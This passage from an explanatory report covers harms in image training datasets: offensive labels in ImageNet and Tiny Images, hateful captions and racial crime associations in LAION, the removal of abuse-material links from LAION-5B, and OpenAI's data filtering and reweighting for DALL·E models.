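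Crawford and Paglen argue that sorting people into categories by appearance is a political act, and that deleting offensive terms or balancing skin tones does not make it neutral. They still welcomed the repair as a first step in a statement printed in The Art Newspaper (2019). The imageability test partly supports their argument, because almost nine in ten of the inoffensive labels failed the team's own standard.

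### Withdrawal compared with repair

Neither response could remove the copies that people had already downloaded. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied the continued use of two other collections that their makers withdrew in 2019, MS-Celeb-1M (faces of public figures) and DukeMTMC (surveillance footage of students). In a 20% sample of the papers that cited these collections, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M, or datasets and models derived from it, 54 times in 2020, and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. The makers of these collections never clearly told people to stop using them, so the plainer request from the makers of Tiny Images may have had more effect. But *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2021) reports that copies of Tiny Images were still circulating, as were copies of ImageNet with the deleted categories intact.

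Derived datasets are harder to deal with. CIFAR-10, one of the most common test sets in machine learning, consists of 60,000 pictures from Tiny Images in ten categories. Its makers relabelled the pictures, so it did not inherit the slurs, but no one re-examined it or the related CIFAR-100 when Tiny Images was withdrawn. Prabhu and Birhane also found that a separate collection from the Chinese company Tencent contained at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that the ImageNet team had judged unsafe. Peng and colleagues note that the software libraries PyTorch and Keras include models already trained on ImageNet, and deleting photographs from a server does not change those models.

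Withdrawing a dataset disrupts research more than repairing it does. By late 2020, more than 1,700 papers had cited Tiny Images, according to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), and researchers who respect the makers' request can no longer rerun experiments that used the full collection. The ImageNet team avoided this problem by leaving the 1,000 challenge categories alone, so new results remain comparable with those from 2012. This also limited the repair's effect, because most researchers had never used the categories it removed. The team also released a version of the challenge pictures with blurred faces, which lowered recognition accuracy by no more than 1%. Blurring makes it harder to identify a woman photographed without her consent, but her photograph stays in the dataset.

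Crawford and Paglen object to withdrawal on different grounds, arguing that it destroys evidence. Companies may have built products on a dataset that outsiders can no longer inspect, so no one can trace the products' errors back to the dataset's labels. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* proposes a compromise in which a dataset's makers stop general distribution but give researchers controlled access to study its contents.

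Publishing an audit carries the opposite risk of directing people to the material. Prabhu and Birhane declined to say how many of the women they could identify or where the pictures were, for fear of drawing attention to them. But they released a file with the paper that gives details of 61 pictures from their hand search. Yang and colleagues listed the unsafe categories only by their WordNet numbers, which anyone can look up. Their approach is probably the better balance, since a list of labels lets others clean their own datasets without exposing anyone in a photograph.

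Each team's response was largely reasonable given its data. People had already checked ImageNet's pictures against their labels, and a dozen students could read through its few thousand doubtful categories. No one had checked the pictures in Tiny Images, and they were too small to check later.

### Documentation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still routinely use both collections, ImageNet through its challenge set and Tiny Images through CIFAR-10. Someone who downloads a copy from a third party may see no warning. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) observes that withdrawn datasets often still appear in peer-reviewed papers, partly because researchers cannot tell which datasets are acceptable. It suggests that hosting sites keep a permanent page for each dataset, explaining any withdrawal even after the files are gone. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine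 Learning Datasets* (2025) advises users to plan for the possibility that a dataset has been withdrawn, and to check its licence and terms of use before working with it.

These measures depend on someone taking responsibility for old data, and the original makers may no longer be working on it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) therefore proposes that government agencies, industry groups and public-interest organisations publish their own lists of datasets to avoid, with a report explaining each decision. Its options range from updating a dataset, by correcting faulty labels and keeping the rest, to retiring it completely.

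## Hateful captions and crime associations in LAION

The makers of ImageNet and Tiny Images started with a list of words and then looked for pictures. The makers of the larger collections that followed instead pair each picture with whatever text a website had attached to it, so a caption can contain anything people write online, including slurs and threats.

The best-known of these collections come from LAION, a German non-profit. LAION-400M (2021) has about 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, and LAION-5B (2022) has more than 5 billion. Developers have used them to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION published both datasets, so researchers could examine them, which most AI companies do not allow with their own.

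### How LAION pairs pictures with text

LAION was built from Common Crawl. The code of a web page often includes "alt-text", a short description of a picture that screen readers can read aloud to blind users. LAION's software collected the web address and alt-text of each picture, downloaded the picture, and used OpenAI's CLIP model to check whether the two matched. CLIP converts pictures and texts into vectors, and its training moves a picture's vector closer to that of its own caption. The software calculated the cosine between the two vectors and discarded the pair if the cosine was below a threshold. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that LAION then deleted the pictures and kept a list of links and captions, so anyone who trains a model on the data has to download the pictures again.

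LAION set the threshold at 0.3 for LAION-400M and lowered it to 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* calculates that 16% of the pairs in LAION-5B score within 0.01 of the threshold, so raising the threshold by 0.01 would have removed 937 million pairs.

The CLIP check measures only whether a caption fits its picture, so a racist caption passes if it describes the picture well enough. The check also rejects harmless captions when CLIP does not recognise what they describe, which can exclude some people's pictures more than others. OpenAI never published the 400 million pairs it used to train CLIP, so outsiders cannot inspect the data on which the filter depends. LAION used separate filters for harmful content, including a classifier that scored how likely each picture was to be unsafe.

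### Hateful captions in a larger dataset

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, investigated whether the captions became more hateful as LAION's datasets grew. They took 100,000 rows from each of the files that make up the two datasets, which gave them 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. A classifier called pysentimiento then scored each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. Their measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions with a score above a chosen threshold $P$:

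$$\text{HCR}(P)=100\times\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(p_i>P)$$

Here $N$ is the number of captions, $p_i$ is the score of caption $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.

With a threshold of 0.5, the rate of hateful captions was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, a relative increase of about 15%. The paper's figure of nearly 12% is more cautious because it compares the top of the 95% confidence interval for the smaller dataset (0.304%) with the bottom of the interval for the larger one (0.341%). Hateful captions were rare in both datasets, but 0.344% of the more than two billion captions in LAION-2B-en is about 8 million.

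Birhane and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the increase but did not test either. LAION may have drawn on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl to reach its target size, and the looser CLIP threshold may have let in worse image-text pairs. Since the two datasets differ in both size and threshold, the comparison cannot show that size alone increased the amount of hate per caption.

The count also depends on what the classifier treats as hate. A headline-style caption saying that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants scored 0.90 for hateful speech, though some readers would consider it ordinary political hostility. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless caption in a thousand, those errors would make up a third of the hits in LAION-400M. Equal error rates in the two datasets would not affect the size of the gap between them, but a larger share of political news in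 LAION-2B-en could have widened it. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no research on how pysentimiento performs on different varieties of English, and they encourage others to repeat the audit with other classifiers.

They also examined LAION's safety classifier, which looks only at the picture. Among LAION-2B-en pairs that it scored as unsafe (0.5 or higher), 6.25% had captions that were probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the "safe" pairs. But there were so many more safe pairs that removing the unsafe ones would leave about two-thirds of the hateful captions in place. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women and accompanied inoffensive pictures. A model trained on such a pair could learn to associate the violent words with an ordinary photograph. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering on both the text and the picture, and publishing the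 raw scores so that users can set their own thresholds, such as a stricter one for a model that will illustrate children's books.

### Which faces models label "criminal"

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested models directly in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, because a small increase in hateful captions does not necessarily make a model more prejudiced. They gave 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset to each of 14 public versions of CLIP, which other developers had trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B-en. The people photographed had consented to take part and stated their own race and gender. They all wore the same grey T-shirt and had neutral expressions, so a model had little besides the face to judge.

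Each model had to match every face to one of eight descriptions, such as "A photo of a criminal". Seven of the labels came from OpenAI's own test of CLIP for bias: animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. The researchers added "human being". If $C_{ij}$ is the cosine between face $i$ and description $j$, the probability of that description is

$$S_{ij}=\frac{\exp(100\,C_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(100\,C_{ik})}$$

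The factor of 100 magnifies small differences, so a description whose cosine is only 0.02 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the probability. The eight probabilities must add up to 1, so a model that scores "human being" as a poor match for a portrait necessarily assigns more probability to the insults.

In the large model design, ViT-L-14, moving from the smaller to the larger dataset raised the probability of the label "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller designs, it fell by 20% and 47%, respectively. The increases appear to be in percentage points. An earlier version of the research, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), found that the score for Black men quintupled, and a summary of that version, *More Scraped Data, Greater Bias*, reports a rise from 14% to 77.4%. ViT-L-14's accuracy on ImageNet improved by 1.5%, so a developer who checked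 only accuracy would have concluded that the larger dataset was better.

The evidence that more data causes this harm is weaker than it appears from these figures. Only three of the designs had versions trained on both datasets, and only one of those was large, so the finding about large models comes from a single design. Differences in training, such as the number of examples processed at once, may also have contributed to the results. Birhane and colleagues warn that the models are brittle and that choosing different labels or wording could easily reverse the results.

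The differences between groups were more consistent, with every model giving Black and Latino faces a higher probability of "criminal" than white and Asian faces, regardless of its training dataset. The researchers also report a preliminary finding that the label correlated strongly with the width of a face relative to its height and with the prominence of the cheekbones. "Criminal" is the kind of label that ImageNet's reviewers had rejected because a photograph cannot show whether it applies.

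### Two hundred million people and the words beside them

Researchers needed to know who appears in LAION's pictures to find out where such associations come from, but the dataset does not record this. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) produced that information for the whole dataset in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They had downloaded 376 million of its pictures in September 2022, before more of the links stopped working. They used an object detector to draw boxes around people and discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because gender is hard to judge at that size. This left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million pictures.

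The team then trained classifiers to label each person's perceived gender and race. They trained them only on pictures whose labels three AI models agreed on, except for some that showed people of both genders. The gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on test pictures labelled in the same way. Race was harder to classify. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier's agreement with human annotators was 0.638, and agreement between two annotators was 0.654. The classifier was therefore about as consistent as a person, but people often disagree about what race someone in a photograph appears to be.

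Men made up about 42% of the people and women 35%, with the rest unclear or mixed. White people were the largest racial group at about 28%, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. For more than half of the people, the classifier could not assign a race.

Girrbach and colleagues next collected every picture whose caption contained one of 63 words related to crime. For each group they calculated

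$$\Delta=\frac{\text{group's share of pictures with crime words}}{\text{group's share of all pictures}}-1$$

leaving out pictures with unclear or mixed identities. A value of 0 means that the group appears beside crime words exactly as often as its numbers would suggest. The figure was +57% for men, and the results by race were:

| Perceived group | Change beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
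| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

An increase of 206% means that a group with 2% of the pictures overall would have about 6% of those with crime words. Alt-text describes a whole picture, so the person shown may be a victim, a police officer or a lawyer rather than a criminal. News coverage of wars may explain part of the Middle Eastern figure, since the same study found that weapons and the military were among the topics most strongly associated with Middle Eastern men. The classifier may explain another part. The team found its training pictures by searching captions for country names and related terms, so the classifier may recognise Middle Eastern people partly by traditional dress. ImageNet's "Bahamian" category similarly consisted mostly of people in costume.

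A model would learn the association whatever its cause. The tone of the captions also varied by race and gender. Among captions that were not neutral, 40% of those for Middle Eastern people were negative, the highest share of any racial group. The share was 33% for men and 21% for women.

In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) audited the larger dataset in a similar way, using a version from which LAION had removed known illegal material in 2024. They sampled about a million links, fewer than half of which still led to the original picture, and analysed the 79,902 faces they found. White people made up 50–60% of the faces, and adults aged 20 to 39 were heavily over-represented. Women were over-represented among younger people, and men among older people. Men had angry expressions more often than chance would predict, and women had happy ones more often. The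 multilingual part was only slightly more racially diverse than the English part and had a larger majority of men.

The exact proportions are uncertain. The two face-analysis tools differed by much more than the sampling margin of error, which was about half a percentage point. One estimated that 57–61% of the faces were male, and the other more than 70%. The classifier for facial expressions was right only 66.4% of the time on a standard test, and it may be biased toward labeling men's faces as angry. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge that separating the dataset's bias from that of the tools would require labels from people, ideally from those in the pictures.

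### How much of a model's gender bias the captions predict

Girrbach and colleagues used their labels to test whether skew in a dataset predicts skew in the models trained on it, as earlier research had mostly assumed. They took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they found the pictures that showed only women or only men and measured the dataset's bias as the share that showed women.

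They measured bias in CLIP with a version of the word embedding association test that uses pictures of people in place of attribute words. The bias for a word $c$ is

$$d(c)=\frac{\bar s_F(c)-\bar s_M(c)}{\sigma(c)}$$

where $\bar s_F(c)$ and $\bar s_M(c)$ are the word's average cosines with pictures of women and of men, and $\sigma(c)$ is the standard deviation of its cosines with all the pictures. A positive value means that CLIP places the word closer to pictures of women. For Stable Diffusion, they had two versions of the model generate pictures from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 usable pictures per word, and calculated the share that showed women.

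The last step was to draw the straight line that best predicts a model's bias for each word from the dataset's bias. The quality of the prediction is measured by $R^2$:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c (y_c-\hat y_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y_c$ is the model's bias for a word, $\hat y_c$ is the line's prediction and $\bar y$ is the average over all words. If the line predicts every word perfectly, $R^2$ is 1. If it does no better than guessing the average each time, $R^2$ is 0.

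For CLIP, $R^2$ was 0.71 when the test pictures came from LAION, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of pictures. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. In summary, Girrbach and colleagues say the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. The prediction was weaker for a second list of words, probably because it contained more general terms, such as adjectives, that often describe things other than people.

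An $R^2$ of 0.64 means that the dataset accounts for 64% of the *variation* between words, such as why "sailor" leans further towards men than "client" does. It does not mean that 64% of the bias came from the data and the model added the rest, because $R^2$ cannot distinguish a model that copies the data's bias from one that amplifies it. If a generator showed women exactly half as often as the dataset did for every word, it would be far more biased than its data, yet the points would fall on a straight line and $R^2$ would be 1.

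The result is also a correlation, because the team did not change the data and retrain a model. LAION-400M predicted the bias of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on parts of LAION-5B, about as well as it predicted the bias of CLIP models trained on LAION-400M itself. Both datasets come from the web and probably share the same skews, so the correlation cannot identify which images caused a model's bias. A stronger test would rebalance or reweight the data, train a new model and measure how its bias changes. The study covers only two perceived genders, which excludes non-binary people and may misclassify others.

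The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white. The crime figures therefore describe the dataset and do not show that models learned the association from it, though they fit the face tests to some extent. The table compares the crime figures with results for ViT-B-16, a smaller model trained on LAION-400M that Birhane and colleagues tested.

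| Group | Change beside crime words | Faces labelled "criminal" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +51% | 66% |
| Latino | +19% | 52% |
| White | −22% | 37% |
| Asian | −22% (East Asian only) | 24% |

Four groups are too few to establish a link between the captions and the model's associations. The groups appear in nearly the same order in both columns, as one would expect if the model had learned the association from the captions, but the increases for South and Southeast Asian people do not fit the pattern.

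### Links to child abuse images and the cleaning of LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, an investigation by its chief technologist (Thiel, 2023). The investigation found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media.

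Investigators can search for such material without looking at it. They compare hashes, which are short codes computed from files, with lists of hashes that child-protection organisations keep for images they have identified as abuse material. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies of a file, while a perceptual hash also matches resized or slightly altered copies. Thiel used both kinds, along with software that analysed the images themselves.

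LAION took LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline and asked users to delete their copies or remove the suspect material. LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It argued that earlier notice would have let it remove the links sooner. LAION had filtered the dataset for illegal content before release but accepted that its filters had missed some.

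LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. In 2023, it had computed hashes of the images to stop anyone from tampering with the dataset by replacing the files behind its links. It could therefore compare these hashes with lists from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Thiel without opening any links.

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
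|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION removed 2,236 links in total, fewer than the sum of the matches, presumably because the lists overlap. The first two lists account for at most 1,147 of these links, so at least 1,089, nearly half, were on Thiel's list alone. LAION's check against the large lists relied on exact matches, so it would have missed altered copies that Thiel's perceptual hashes could find.

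LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound on links to abuse material known to its partners, since many of the links are probably dead. The original dataset could have contained more abuse material, because no list includes images that nobody has reported. LAION partly addressed this by also removing images that its safety classifier scored above 0.95 and whose text a keyword filter flagged as suspicious. Most of the known abuse images had scored above 0.99. This step removed about 65 million image-text pairs, or 1.1% of the dataset. A stricter version, with a threshold of 0.45, removed 176 million.

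The large number of deletions also makes the illegal links harder to find. Someone who looks for them by comparing the old dataset with the new one will get a list of tens of millions of links, nearly all of them irrelevant. People who hold old copies can use the same comparison to clean them. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children, even though the pictures were legal.

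None of this changed the models developers had already trained. The Stanford report recommended that companies retire image generators trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reported that the company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. As with ImageNet, people who had already downloaded a copy could keep using it.

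### Abuse material in companies' training data

AI companies have since found similar material in their unpublished data. In the United States, online services report suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning its training data. Other companies submitted more than 12,000 reports about training data.

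According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, a reporting form with a single "Generative AI" checkbox led many people to wrongly conclude from the increase that AI systems were producing huge numbers of abuse images. Companies ticked the box both for images that AI had made and for existing images in training data. Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025, and said that none of its reports involved AI-generated images. Its software had compared training files with hashes of known abuse images.

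Many of the reports may not have involved abuse images. Amazon told Bloomberg, whose investigation appears in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), that it deliberately matched files loosely, which produced a high percentage of false positives. Amazon says it removed the flagged files before training, and a loose threshold suits that purpose because losing some harmless pictures matters little. It is much less suitable for reports to an organisation that has to find victims and offenders. Amazon could have used the loose threshold to delete files and a stricter one, or human review, to decide which to report.

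The reports also contained too little information for NCMEC to act on. Amazon said it got the data from outside sources and didn't have details of their origin. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company says it warned NCMEC about this in 2024. Without the source, NCMEC cannot ask a website to take an image down, so the image may remain online after a company deletes its own copy. LAION's datasets recorded the web address of every picture, and a company has to do the same when it collects data if it wants its reports to be useful.

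Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had also found and reported suspected abuse material in their training data. Meta said it scans for such material but did not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it scans and has had nothing to report. Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection tools, said requests for help cleaning datasets had increased greatly from the previous year. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published documentation for a classifier that detects child abuse images. A classifier can in principle recognise an image that no one has reported before, which a hash list cannot do.

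## Removing violent and sexual images before training DALL·E 2

Classifiers can also remove whole categories of legal images from a dataset. In 2022, OpenAI used them to remove graphic violence and sexual content from the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator that learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. The aim was to keep the model from drawing such scenes on request, or by accident in response to an innocent prompt. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of this work but kept the dataset private, so outsiders cannot check the company's figures as they could with LAION.

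### Training a filter from a few hundred examples

OpenAI first wrote a specification of what counted as violent or sexual. It then collected a few hundred examples for each category, some that belonged in it and some that did not. A classifier trained on so few examples makes many mistakes, but labelling random images is a slow way to improve it. If one image in a hundred is violent, people have to look at about 10,000 to find 100 violent ones. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose the images that people label next. It used one method for each kind of error.

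The first method reduced false alarms. OpenAI set the threshold low enough for the classifier to flag nearly every harmful image it could detect, along with many harmless ones, and people labelled images from the flagged group. Most were harmless, so the new labels helped correct the classifier's false alarms, and the labellers saw less disturbing material. This method can't find harmful images that the classifier misses, because people only check the images it flags.

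OpenAI used the second method to find those missed images. It trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled data, and tested each version on the rest. This showed which harmful images the classifier tended to mistake for harmless ones. OpenAI then searched the unlabelled collection for similar-looking pictures and had people label them. If the classifier often missed black-and-white war photographs, for example, the search would find more of them. The method would not help with types of harmful images that were absent from the labelled examples.

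For the final run over the whole dataset, OpenAI chose thresholds that favoured recall over precision, so the filters caught more violent and sexual images but also removed more acceptable ones. It reasoned that developers can teach a model something new later by training it on more data, but that making it forget what it has learned is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

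Removing this many images probably did little damage to the quality of the pictures the model generated. OpenAI separately removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset, and human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on the remaining images. Duplicates are less useful for training than distinct images, but this result suggests that which images OpenAI removed mattered more than how many.

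### Why the filtered model drew fewer women

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, a predecessor of DALL·E 2, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit or graphic content when prompted for it, though OpenAI did not publish the size of the reduction. It was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model's images showed more men than women, and the filtered model's images showed almost only men.

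OpenAI suggested two causes. Women may appear in sexualised pictures more often than men, so even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have wrongly flagged harmless pictures of women more often than those of men. Later research makes the second explanation more plausible. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Leu and colleagues that classifiers for explicit images make this mistake more often with women. OpenAI did not measure how much each cause contributed.

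The filters used only the pictures, but each picture had a caption, so OpenAI could count words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. Both fell by more than the dataset as a whole, which shrank by 5%, probably because filters for sexual and violent content are more likely to flag pictures of people than pictures of landscapes or objects.

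These counts confirm that the filters affected women more, but they do not fully explain the pictures of CEOs. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have gone from 50% of their combined uses to about 48%:

$$\frac{0.86}{0.86+0.94}\approx 0.478$$

A change this small seems unlikely to turn a mostly male set of pictures into one with almost no women. The filters may have removed a much larger share of women from the kinds of pictures the model associates with CEOs, or the model may have amplified a modest change in the data. OpenAI did not publish the counts for "ceo" or say how many pictures it generated for the comparison.

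### Reweighting the images that remain

OpenAI tried to undo the side effect without putting the deleted images back. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a dataset with equal numbers of each. If there were 100 of each, 50 cats and 25 dogs would remain, and a model trained on them would draw cats twice as often as dogs. Doubling the training penalty for every dog picture restores the balance, because it has the same effect as including each one twice.

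A real dataset has too many categories to correct by hand, so OpenAI needed a way to calculate a weight for each image automatically. Let $p_U(x)$ and $p_F(x)$ be the probabilities of drawing an image like $x$ from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, and let $L(x)$ be the training penalty for that image. The aim is to reproduce the average penalty on the unfiltered data using only filtered images:

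$$\sum_x p_U(x)\,L(x)=\sum_x p_F(x)\,\frac{p_U(x)}{p_F(x)}\,L(x)$$

The correct weight is therefore $p_U(x)/p_F(x)$. Neither probability is easy to calculate for an image, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. OpenAI drew images from the two datasets in equal numbers and trained a classifier to predict which dataset each one came from. With equal numbers, the ideal prediction is

$$P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)=\frac{p_U(x)}{p_U(x)+p_F(x)}$$

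and dividing it by the probability of the other answer gives the weight:

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}=\frac{p_U(x)}{p_F(x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In the example with pets, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so their weight is 1.5. Cats make up 1/2 and 2/3, so their weight is 0.75. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, as before.

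This only works if the classifier is fairly weak. Every filtered image also appears in the unfiltered dataset, so the only difference between the two is the set of images that the filters removed. A very powerful classifier could learn the filters' exact rule. Because every remaining image passed the filters, it would then give them all the same weight (about 0.95 if the filters removed 5%), which would correct nothing. A weaker classifier detects only broad categories, such as "dog" or "woman", so it can detect that a category is rarer after filtering but can't predict whether the filters would remove a particular picture. OpenAI used a small version of CLIP, the model that LAION used to match pictures with captions, and trained only a simple linear classifier on top of it.

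OpenAI then trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights. On the prompts where it had noticed bias, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. OpenAI also repeated the word count, multiplying each caption by the weight of its image. The changes for "woman" and "man" shrank to a 1% rise for one and a 1% fall for the other, which narrowed the gap between them from 8 percentage points to 2. It is unclear which word rose, because OpenAI lists the two words in the opposite order from its earlier figures. The weights came from the images alone, so the improvement in the captions is reasonably good evidence that the method works, although OpenAI describes the count as only a proxy for bias.

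Reweighting cannot restore a category that the filters removed completely, because no images remain to reweight. It also cannot replace lost variety, since a model trained on one picture of a woman twice learns less than it would from two different pictures. High weights could also encourage memorisation. OpenAI found that earlier models sometimes reproduced training images that had many near-duplicates, and giving an image a weight of 4 is similar to adding three copies of it. The risk is probably low for weights this small.

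Even a perfect correction would leave the model with the bias of the unfiltered data, which already favoured male CEOs. OpenAI treated that bias as a separate problem. According to a 2022 press report archived by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's list of DALL·E 2's risks used pictures of lawyers and flight attendants as examples of gender and racial bias.

### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that, for the next version, the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. OpenAI says it "lowered the threshold", which would normally mean removing more images but here meant removing fewer. The change enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

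Loosening the filters is a better solution than reweighting where the deleted images were harmless, because it restores real images instead of giving more weight to those that remain. It also leaves more borderline material in the data. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images, especially of women, when the prompt had not asked for them. One such prompt described two men chasing a woman. OpenAI treats this as a general tendency of image generators, though the looser filters may have contributed.

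OpenAI trained another classifier to check the model's output for suggestive pictures. OpenAI first labelled the classifier's training images according to whether their prompts were safe, but unsafe prompts often produced harmless pictures, so many labels were wrong. Cleaning the labels helped, but the classifier still missed images in which only a small area was offensive. OpenAI therefore made new examples by pasting part of a suggestive picture into a harmless one, which raised detection from 48% to 64% on a test of 64 difficult images. When the classifier flagged a picture, the system generated a new one and steered it away from suggestive content. The rate of suggestive pictures fell to 0.7% on prompts designed to provoke them.

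The pictures of people that early users generated tended to show young white women, so OpenAI also had ChatGPT add more diverse descriptions of people to vague prompts. This changes the output but not what the model learned, and it sometimes mistakenly added people to scenes that had none.

### Evidence on filtering from other image models

Another image generator, Stable Diffusion, offers some evidence that filtering training data limits what a model can produce. Its first version learned from largely unfiltered web images, but the developers removed adult content from the LAION data used to train version 2.0. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that people who made sexual images found version 2.0 unhelpful, but notes that changes to the model's design or users' preferences may also have contributed.

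A model can still produce unsafe images after its training data has been filtered. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained generators on datasets stripped of every image that a filter flagged as unsafe, and all of them still produced some unsafe images. The rate was 23.1% for a model trained on real images instead of synthetic ones. Filtering caused no systematic loss of quality, but further training on attractive pictures could reduce its benefit, even though four automated judges had rated all of those pictures safe. A developer therefore needs to test the model both after pretraining and once it is finished.

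Some recent open datasets use filters that resemble OpenAI's. *MONET* (2026) removed an image if any of three classifiers flagged it, which favours recall, like a low threshold. A check of the 100 nearest neighbours of a few known explicit images then found no further harmful content. The safety filters removed 2.1% of the images in total, less than half the share OpenAI removed, but some of the sources had already been filtered.

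*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) observes that developers rarely give this much detail about their own models. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) mentions a filter for sexual, violent and offensive images but does not explain how the filter affects different groups. The *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Google removed unsafe and violent images and that specialist teams evaluated representation, but it does not give the results of that evaluation.

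### Demographic bias in newer systems

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) is more informative. OpenAI compared DALL·E 3 with the image generator built into GPT-4o, using prompts that did not specify gender or race, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". It generated 20 results per prompt to see how often they varied. These are the figures for pictures of individuals:

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
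|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

GPT-4o did better on every measure, but for more than half of the prompts it still produced people of only one gender in all 20 attempts. The comparison can't show how much filtering contributed, because the two systems differ in many other ways. OpenAI planned to reduce the remaining bias mainly in post-training, partly by adding more diverse examples.

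Different prompts probably explain why the 86% figure for men seems to contradict OpenAI's earlier finding that DALL·E 3 tended to draw women. The earlier finding drew on requests from early users, who may have asked for women more often, while the 2025 test used vague descriptions. To find out whether a filter has changed a model's bias, a developer therefore has to use the same prompts before and after filtering, as OpenAI did with GLIDE.

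Video generators show similar problems. For its *Veo 3 Tech Report*, Google generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions and found that the results appeared to skew towards lighter skin when the prompt did not mention race. According to an article archived by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI told WIRED that it was researching how to change its training data and adjust prompts to make Sora's videos less biased, but declined to give details. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) warns that "overcorrections can be equally harmful".

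Removing explicit images also leaves other biases in place. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), 60 social media users evaluated 1,200 generated images. Although the developers had trained the models on data meant to be free of explicit content, 22% of the images contained sexualised content and 86.5% showed people with lighter skin.

OpenAI's more recent documentation focuses on blocking harmful requests and outputs. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, mentions safety classifiers for training data and reports that OpenAI's main model showed an unsafe image for 1.09% of prompts designed to elicit one. It gives separate results for categories such as hate and violence, but none for gender or race. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) has no demographic results either. Neither card repeats the caption count from 2022, which took OpenAI only a few minutes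 and would show whether its filters still remove more pictures of women than of men.

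## Word lists and toxicity classifiers on Common Crawl

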